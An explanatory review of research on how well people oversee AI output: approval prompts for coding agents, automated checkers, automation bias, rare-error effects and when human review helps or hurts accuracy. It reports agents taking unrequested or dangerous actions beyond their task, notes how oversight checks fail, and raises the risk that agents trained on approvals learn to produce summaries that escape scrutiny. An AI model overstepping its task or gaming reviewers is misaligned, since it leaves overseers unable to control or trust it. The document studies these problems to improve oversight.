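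Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. That is a lower detection rate than the 25% to 35% for physicians reviewing faulty message drafts. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

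Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the checker disagreed, which is enough to work out the overlap:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the checker would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the checker alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the checker allowed. They caught only six, perhaps because some commands were harder for both people and the checker to identify as dangerous. An employer who divides the work between people and an automated checker can't assume that each will catch what the other misses.

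Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment to explain why the checker was replacing approval prompts as the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and developers whose own files were at risk might have read the prompts more carefully. The comparison also doesn't account for the drawbacks of wrongly blocking actions. A checker that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands, even though developers couldn't have used it.

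The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the checker. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own settings, and flagged sessions are not typical.

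Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). This advice is compatible with the testers' poor results, because someone reviewing one important change knows that it matters, while the testers had no warning that one of their prompts was different. The cost condition for review also implies that even a weak reviewer can be worthwhile when a missed error would be very expensive.

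### Why do people approve dangerous actions?

The drop from 17% to 5% suggests that attention fades as people answer more prompts. They may be getting tired, or they may reasonably expect the next prompt to be harmless after seeing 50 harmless ones. A break would help a tired reviewer but would do little for one who has learned that the prompts are nearly always safe. Testers who answered more than 50 prompts may also have been quicker and less careful from the start.

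Showing people fewer prompts does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, purchases and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who answered a prompt for every action approved 40.3% of these seven. In a second group, an AI model let eight actions through automatically and people answered prompts for the other ten, but they approved 46.1% of the seven.

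A third group began by setting rules for what the agent could do alone, what it had to ask about and what it could never do. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it 66.8% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the other two, because these participants had already banned some of the actions they disliked most. Of all the actions that went beyond the task, 60% still went ahead. A session of 18 prompts is probably too short to cause much fatigue, so Yan's experiment provides little evidence about what happens after a hundred.

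The people who answered all 18 prompts refused about 60% of the overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The prompts described each action in plain language, and people had reason to object several times in a few minutes. But approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Among those who answered every prompt, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was away.

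Hossain and colleagues tested whether more context helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 approval decisions each, half of them unsafe, and compared four versions of the prompt, showing each to 20 volunteers.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
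| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, with the relevant steps linked together | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The volunteers approved fewer unsafe actions when they saw more information, though the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. They also took longer. At these speeds, 100 prompts would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 64 minutes with the full log. Half of the actions were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use, so the volunteers were probably more alert than someone at work would be.

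Knowing about the risks of AI agents doesn't seem to be enough to make people check agents' actions before approving them. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that chance could explain. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

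### Do people review plans better than single actions?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of action prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The 97% figure alone does not show that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of actions if only one in a hundred were unsafe. Showing that people also approve actions they should refuse requires an experiment with a command known to be dangerous.

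The higher rejection rate for plans could mean that people read them more carefully. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, so Claude Code has a mode in which Claude lists all its intended steps and the user can edit them before work starts. It says that users tend to most want to exercise judgement on the overall strategy.

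But a plan also contains more to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps, whether they appear in a prompt or a plan. If the objections are independent and one is enough to reject the plan, the user will reject about 39% of plans with 16 steps. So the whole gap could arise even if people check plans and prompts equally carefully. People may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, and changing course is easier before the agent has done any work. Neither rejection rate measures how many bad proposals people caught.

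Research on plan review gives mixed results. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. People who could edit the plan and the steps fixed some of the agent's errors, but in some tasks their edits made the plan worse. Plausible plans also led people to trust the agent when it was wrong. Today's agents are much better, but their remaining bad plans may be harder to recognise.

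Developers have practical reasons to concentrate on plans. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers found it easier to change a design at the start than to repair code later. But several treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and judged the code by the quality of the plan. That fails when the agent departs from its plan, or when the plan is too general to reveal the danger. For example, a user might sensibly approve a plan to "remove old test files" and still need to see which files the agent is about to delete.

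People can also check an agent's work at chosen points during a task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared this with checking only at the end. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred the intermediate checks. These checks also reduced average task completion time by 13.5%, because participants caught mistakes before the agent built on them.

Reviewing a plan is probably a good way to catch a wrong approach but a poor way to catch a specific dangerous command. To test this directly, researchers could show some people a dangerous step in a plan and show others the same step in an approval prompt.

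### What experienced users do

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study suggests that people change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping, typically about 45 seconds.)

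Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. On this view, a user who has turned off approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. The company argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

There are other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and some may be changing a default setting they never liked. Many interruptions have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task, but only 34%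 said they do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

Interrupting an agent also works only if someone is watching it. In the survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, but the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did. They mostly gave their agents small tasks and checked the results afterwards. Even an attentive user can't take back an email the agent has already sent. The usage study measured how often people interrupted, not how many harmful actions they stopped, so it can't show whether experienced users supervise agents better or just differently.

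### Does the design of agents make oversight harder?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people review agents' work poorly largely because of how companies build the agents. Developers judge an agent mainly by its speed, accuracy and output, and leave oversight to the user. The user has to judge whether each step is safe, remember the plan and foresee what could go wrong, while also doing their own work. The agent produces reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them.

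Mitchell and colleagues also draw on psychology. People handle routine decisions quickly and by habit, and find it hard to switch to slow, deliberate thinking mid-task. An agent that asks for many easy approvals encourages this habit, but safety then depends on the user breaking it when a dangerous request appears. They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires.

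The paper also warns of a problem if companies train agents on users' approvals. A tired user may approve a confident, easily skimmed summary without checking it. If the company counts that approval as a success, training may push the agent towards more such summaries, which get less scrutiny. This is plausible, but the paper offers no direct evidence that it has happened.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that people using a search engine evaluate results, while people using an agent have to authorise actions during a task, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The usage study shows that people adapt in some ways, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors as a result.

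Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but say no interface can fully prevent fatigue in a long session. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved unsafe actions less than half as often with the most informative prompt as with the shortest one, so design probably matters. Even with that prompt, they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions, and they rated the work as considerably more demanding.

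The evidence that people review short, repetitive prompts poorly is stronger than the evidence that agents inevitably push people out of the review process. Companies can change what they ask people to approve. In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who accept that default no longer have to answer a prompt for every action, but they have fewer chances to notice what the agent is doing.

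## What makes people more likely to accept a wrong output?

Law students reviewing debt cases caught most of their AI assistant's errors, while most testers supervising a coding agent approved a dangerous command. The two groups differed in training, time per decision and how often they encountered errors, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Experiments that change one condition at a time give better evidence, but they exist for only some of the likely causes, such as the effort needed to correct an error. Evidence on the others comes mostly from surveys.

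### The effort of making a correction

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on 2,784 US residents who do short paid tasks online. Bengio and colleagues use it to illustrate automation bias. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that was supposedly from an AI, which the participant marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote these figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task. They scored only the last seven answers, for which four of the figures were wrong and three were right.

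The experiment randomly varied three things. Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the rest only had to click. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect. Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

People who had to type in a value rejected fewer figures, so they missed more of the AI's errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%). After adjustments for age, attitudes and other differences, accuracy was about the same in both groups. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid the extra work as weak and show its size only in charts. Bengio and colleagues mention the missed errors in their summary but not the accuracy result.

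The typing requirement may have made people look for the right value before objecting, and some would then have found that the AI was already correct. But even if accuracy stays the same, such a requirement can lose money when missed errors are expensive. Suppose a similar requirement in the office from the one-task model prevents five needless $40 repairs but lets through three more $500 errors, each of which would have cost $40 to fix. The office would be $1,180 worse off even though its reviewers made two fewer mistakes.

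Neither of the other two changes had a clear effect. People who had seen three wrong figures at the start caught about as many later errors as people who had seen three right ones. The bonus didn't improve accuracy, but it was worth only 7.5 pence to a participant with an average chance of winning, so this is weak evidence about larger rewards.

### Attitude to AI and confidence in it

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitude to AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This is weaker evidence of a cause than the finding on the typing requirement, because nobody can assign attitudes at random.

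The design also favoured sceptics, since four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors but rejects 30% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 20%. In this task, the sceptic would judge 70% of the figures correctly and the enthusiast 69%. If only 5% of the figures were wrong, the sceptic would still score 70%, but the enthusiast would score 79%. Hiring sceptics as reviewers therefore makes more sense for an unreliable AI than for a reliable one.

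People's confidence in AI on a particular task may matter more than their general trust in it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. The respondents said they had thought critically in 59% of the 936 tasks they described, for example by checking the output against another source. The odds that they reported critical thinking were about half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, and about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the analysis included confidence on the specific task.

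The survey can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less critically, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Thinking less critically could instead keep people confident, because someone who rarely checks AI outputs will find few errors. The task could also explain both, since people who ask AI to fix the grammar of an email may be confident in it and see little to think about. Respondents also judged their own thinking, and some confused needing less effort with thinking less critically. The survey didn't record whether any output was wrong, so a respondent who accepted an AI answer without much thought may well have accepted a correct one.

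### Expertise and seniority

People can catch an error only if they know enough to recognise it. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke one of the task's definitions, even though every screen showed the rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 58 of the 319 respondents said they had difficulty inspecting AI output, for instance because they didn't know the subject.

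Experts still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Among the radiologists who read mammograms with AI suggestions, the very experienced did much better than beginners when the suggestion was wrong, but they were still right less than half the time.

Seniority may also affect where people look for a second opinion. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries for *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026). Most said they would not be comfortable putting AI-written code into a live product without human review, and this caution appeared at every level of experience. But about half said they often turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues. Senior staff did this noticeably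 less than junior and mid-level staff. Mid-level staff were the most likely to say they ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted a language model to complete their work.

Senior engineers' habits may protect them, because a colleague or a manual can reveal an error that asking the same model again might not. The survey doesn't test this, because it asked about habits, not errors. It was also small and comes with a warning against treating its results as estimates for the whole profession.

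### Time pressure and workload

In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 44 people gave lack of time as a reason for not thinking critically. One was a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, and used AI to save time.

Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's review of older automation as showing that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their mental workload is high. This evidence is fairly strong for automation in general, but much of it predates language models.

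Spending more time on a check doesn't always make it better. People in the emissions experiment spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on right ones. Those who took longer over the whole task missed fewer errors, after adjustment for other differences, but they also rejected more correct figures.

A heavier workload can also cancel out an improvement in accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by 50%.

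### Confident wording

A language model can leave out caveats that would prompt a reader to check its answer. Okumura gave four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, business data in which two things rose together but neither clearly caused the other. A warning against assuming a cause appeared in 92% to 100% of responses to prompts for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% of responses to prompts for practical advice. A short request to reconsider the causal relationship brought the warning back in most cases.

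The models therefore left out the warning most often when a manager would be about to act on the answer. But Okumura tested only models, so the study can't show how many people would have checked the advice if it had included the warning. The closest evidence on people is that the dermatologists more often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. It is therefore plausible that wording makes people more likely to accept a wrong output, but the evidence is mostly indirect.

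### Personal accountability

Bengio and colleagues say that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. They list making people more accountable among the proposed remedies, based on research outside AI. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, a pharmacist double-checked a document because an error could lead to suspension, while a marketing worker left verification to another part of the team. Of the 319 respondents, 116 mentioned avoiding bad outcomes as a reason to think critically, and 11 said that thinking critically wasn't part of their job.

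These explanations are self-reported, and respondents may prefer to describe themselves as responsible. Accountability also has limits, since some lawyers still cite invented cases in filings they personally sign. Of the causes considered here, this one has the least direct evidence from people reviewing generative AI.

### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first examined it. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did.

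The effect matters because real targets are often even rarer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rate of targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

People accept wrong outputs partly because they search less. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also want more evidence before reporting a target, which reduces both false alarms and correct detections.

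Adding reviewers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of them, even though they knew the percentage in advance. A majority vote of seven students did even worse, because voting amplifies a mistake that most people make.

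Rarer targets don't always lead to more misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. An AI error as obvious as a missing page might therefore remain easy to catch no matter how rare it became.

### Can a better AI lower the detection rate?

If the same effect applies to AI output, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. Suppose, for example, that 80% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones look odd to a reviewer. If 100 drafts in 1,000 are wrong, 80 wrong drafts and 90 right ones will look odd, so an odd-looking draft has a 47% chance of being wrong. If a better AI gets only 10 drafts in 1,000 wrong, 8 wrong drafts and 99 right ones will look odd, and the chance falls to about 7%. A reviewer who investigates every odd-looking draft from the first AI may stop investigating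 those from the better AI. The share of errors caught could then fall from 80% to zero, even though the reviewer still notices the same things.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a similar result from the time that checking takes. In this model, the chance of finding an error that is present grows with each minute of checking, but each minute adds less than the one before. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute costs more than it is expected to save. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above

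average time to find an error ÷ (L − f)

with L, the missed-error cost, and f, the cost of fixing a caught error, both measured in minutes. Lijo's example uses 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to fix it and 600 to deal with one that gets through, so the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. Above this rate, the reviewer checks just long enough to reduce the errors that get through to 0.85% of drafts. The detection rate follows from that:

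| AI's error rate | Best checking time per draft | Detection rate | Missed errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

In this model, cutting the AI's error rate from 10% to 1% saves a lot of checking time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. The exact figures depend on the assumption about how quickly people find errors.

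A lower detection rate does not necessarily mean more harm. If an AI improves from 100 errors per 1,000 drafts to 10, at most 10 can get through, so more can get through than before only if the reviewer was catching more than 90 of the original 100. The danger is that an employer measures a reviewer's detection rate on an error-prone AI, assumes the same rate holds for its successor, and might then use the new system for documents where a single missed error is very expensive.

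No published experiment appears to have shown that improving a language model lowers the share of its errors that people catch. A direct test would give reviewers the same model errors at different frequencies. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that more accurate output may be harder to verify because errors are rarer, but it relies on research about human inspectors. Lijo varied the error rate, but used an AI reviewer, which checked more when told that errors were more common. The coding-agent testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which fits the prediction but could also be explained by tiredness.

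People can over-rely on an AI even when its errors are common. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its answers still adopted the wrong ones more often than not.

### A mental shortcut or a sensible saving of effort?

People may skip checks because they use a mental shortcut, assuming the AI is right without considering whether to trust this particular answer. Bengio and colleagues describe the preference for such shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. Or they may skip checks because errors are rare and minor enough that looking for them isn't worth the time, as in the one-task model once the AI is right 99% of the time. In that case a worker is right not to check, even though some of the accepted drafts will be wrong.

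Someone saving effort sensibly should check more when the stakes rise, when checking gets easier or when they learn that errors are common. Someone using a shortcut should respond much less to these changes. Some evidence suggests that people do respond. Lijo cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 55 respondents said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial.

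*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also points to saving effort as a reason people accept wrong outputs. Nine of the studies it reviewed found automation bias and four didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the answer. The review suggests that many participants in earlier studies had no reason to check. But the experts also knew more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge.

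Other results are hard to explain as people sensibly saving effort. Most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the life-support experiment had already opened the readings that contradicted it. In visual search, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but that rarity had a stronger effect than reward. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly. Only one worked, and it also increased false alarms.

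Both explanations are probably right for different failures. Saving effort better explains why people don't open a source than why they open it and miss the contradiction. The low-prevalence effect is partly sensible when misses and false alarms are equally harmful, since someone who calls every cell healthy is right 90% of the time if 10% are cancerous. The effect becomes a serious problem when a miss is far more harmful than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

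People can also check less because they underestimate how often the AI errs, a choice that would be sensible if their estimate were right. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does can save about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra missed errors turn that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes.

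An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the stakes and the error rate independently, telling reviewers both, and recording which sources they open. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Reviewers who misjudge the error rate need accurate figures for the kind of work they check. If checking is too slow to be worthwhile, the employer can make it quicker. If the losses fall on customers, the employer can give reviewers a stronger reason to prevent them. These remedies will do little for reviewers who open the right page but don't take it in. They need a task that makes the contradiction harder to overlook. Where errors are rare and do little harm, the employer may do best to let people skip the check.

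## When does human review add nothing or make results worse?

Skipping human review can be the right choice even if review took no time or money, because reviewers sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. When an AI system is more accurate than its reviewer on yes-or-no questions, the AI is right in most of their disagreements. A reviewer who always follows their own judgement therefore makes the results worse, and the review also takes time. This is the main reason to doubt that AI needs human review to be beneficial.

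### Errors caught and right answers overturned

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, while its reviewer would get only 70 right alone. If the reviewer corrects 4 of the 10 wrong answers and spoils 2 of the 90 right ones, the final score is 92. If they spoil 6, it is 88. Review raises accuracy when

(1 − p) × d > p × w

where p is the probability that the AI is right, d is the detection rate and w is the share of right answers that the reviewer overturns. (This assumes that the reviewer fixes every error they catch.) With an AI that is right 90% of the time, d must be more than nine times w. With one that is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of the errors can overturn only about one right answer in 200 before doing more harm than good.

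This condition does not include the reviewer's own accuracy. A reviewer who would score 70 alone can still improve on an AI that scores 90, provided they object mostly when the AI is wrong.

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI system helped the physicians, but their final answers were less accurate than the AI's own. The AI was right in 87.5% of decisions, while the physicians who had seen its answers were right in only 82.6%. They gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where the AI was right. The AI was right seven times as often as it was wrong, so to match its accuracy, the physicians needed to catch its wrong answers at seven times the rate at which they overturned its right ones. They caught them at only about three times that rate.

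The law students in the Los Angeles court study were also less accurate than their AI assistant when they worked alone. With its help, they removed slightly more errors than they added, but the gain over the assistant alone could have been due to chance.

### Radiologists and fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well professionals use an AI that outperforms most of them. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition. The AI was an image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays, with no access to patients' histories. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answers.

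In a study of radiologists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average, and they took 4% longer. Their estimates moved closer to the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it. Seeing the AI's estimates made their readings more accurate when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. These effects roughly cancelled out.

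Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' readings, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. Even so, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it would be best to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hadn't seen its estimate. Rajpurkar, a co-author of the study, later joined the physician Eric Topol in calling for separate roles for AI and radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

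In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied overrides outside an experiment, using scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 54% of the later scans that there was no clot. Many of these overrides may have been false alarms, but treatment could have cleared some of the clots, and patients who get a second scan may differ from those who don't.

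The fact-checking experiment involved amateurs. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with a bonus for each correct answer. The AI was GPT-4o, which gave a probability that each statement was true. In the second of two rounds, in September 2024, the researchers compared several ways of dividing the work:

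| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its probability | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who did not see its probability | 74.7% |

Having people decide every case was slightly worse than using the AI alone. People did help on statements where the AI's confidence was low, which in the best arrangement meant a probability between 33% and 69%. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, no better than a coin toss, people in the first round were right 62% of the time. Showing them the AI's probability on the low-confidence statements made almost no difference.

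Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accurate decisions would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with internet access. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of labour between people and the model would reach 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of the statements. The 83.0% and 86.7% figures are predictions based on how people behaved in 2024.

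The model's true accuracy is probably higher than measured, because the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked.

### How should people combine their own view with the AI's?

The researchers compared people using AI with an ideal reasoner to find out why they did worse than they could have. The ideal reasoner follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose a fact-checker starts with no idea whether a statement is true. Their own search favours "true" by 4 to 1, and the AI's evidence favours "false" by 9 to 1. If the two are independent, the combined odds of "true" are 4 × 1/9, or 4 to 9. That is a 31% chance, so the fact-checker should call the statement false.

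People can depart from this benchmark by giving their own evidence too much weight (overconfidence) or the AI's evidence too little (AI neglect). Either can lead to under-reliance, in which people keep their own answer when the AI has better evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues report estimated weights for both groups. A weight of 1 is ideal, and a weight of 1.6, for example, means that the person treats odds of 4 to 1 as if they were 4 to the power of 1.6, or about 9 to 1. Applied to the invented statement, the weights give these results:

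| | Weight on own evidence | Weight on AI's evidence | Judged chance that the statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 1 | 1 | 31% |
| Fact-checkers | 1.6 | 0.8 | 61% |
| Radiologists | 0.87 | 0.26 | 65% |

Both groups would wrongly conclude that the statement was probably true, but for different reasons. The fact-checkers' main problem was overconfidence. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Removing their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 for removing their AI neglect.

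Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that AI neglect explained almost all of the radiologists' under-response to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to advice. This is only a hypothesis, since the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems.

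The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow raises both the radiologist's and the AI's estimates of the chance of disease, the radiologist may count it twice. This mistake could explain why the AI's help sometimes made radiologists worse. AI neglect can't explain it, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

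*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out when this double-counting does harm. If the AI's information overlaps little with the person's, its help always improves the decision. With more overlap, a weak AI makes the person less accurate, and only a sufficiently capable one makes up for the double-counting. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) adds that when the AI's help does harm, trusting it somewhat too little can protect accuracy. Part of the radiologists' AI neglect may therefore have limited the damage from their double-counting.

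It isn't clear which radiologists benefit from AI help. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that the benefit depends on ability and on how well a radiologist's confidence matches their accuracy. An earlier reanalysis, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that neither radiologists' characteristics nor their performance without AI predicted who would benefit.

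These measurements are possible only when the AI gives a probability. As Moehring told Krass, researchers have no such benchmark for most uses of generative AI. A drafted contract doesn't come with odds that a lawyer could compare with their own opinion, so nobody can calculate how much weight the lawyer should have given the draft.

### The same result with an AI label

The radiologists may have been cautious partly because of this particular AI. In late 2025, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich ran a survey experiment with 372 Danish primary care physicians to isolate the effect of the label (*AI Adoption by Human Experts*, 2026). Each physician read six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. They estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated again.

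The researchers told a random half of the physicians that the result came from an AI tool that predicts laboratory results from patient records, and the other half that it came from a dipstick test, a paper strip routinely used on urine samples. They stated the same accuracy for both: a positive result for 80% of infected patients and a negative result for 60% of uninfected ones. The two groups should therefore have responded in the same way.

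Participants changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 41% less after an AI result. Among those with the AI tool, 34% barely changed their estimates in most of their cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick.

Physicians had the most trouble with negative AI results. At the stated accuracy, a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one, and someone who thinks an infection is 50% likely should lower that estimate to 25% after a negative result. The estimates by Huang and colleagues imply that physicians would lower it to about 23% after a negative dipstick but only to 35% after a negative AI result. Physicians were also 38% less likely to drop a planned antibiotic when the negative result came from the AI. The invented patients had no true diagnosis, so the study can't show which prescriptions were mistakes, but it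 suggests that AI neglect can lead to unnecessary treatment.

The Danish physicians double-counted evidence too. In a later part of the survey, some saw a positive dipstick result alongside a positive AI result. They prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often as when they had seen the AI result alone, even though the researchers had told them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account.

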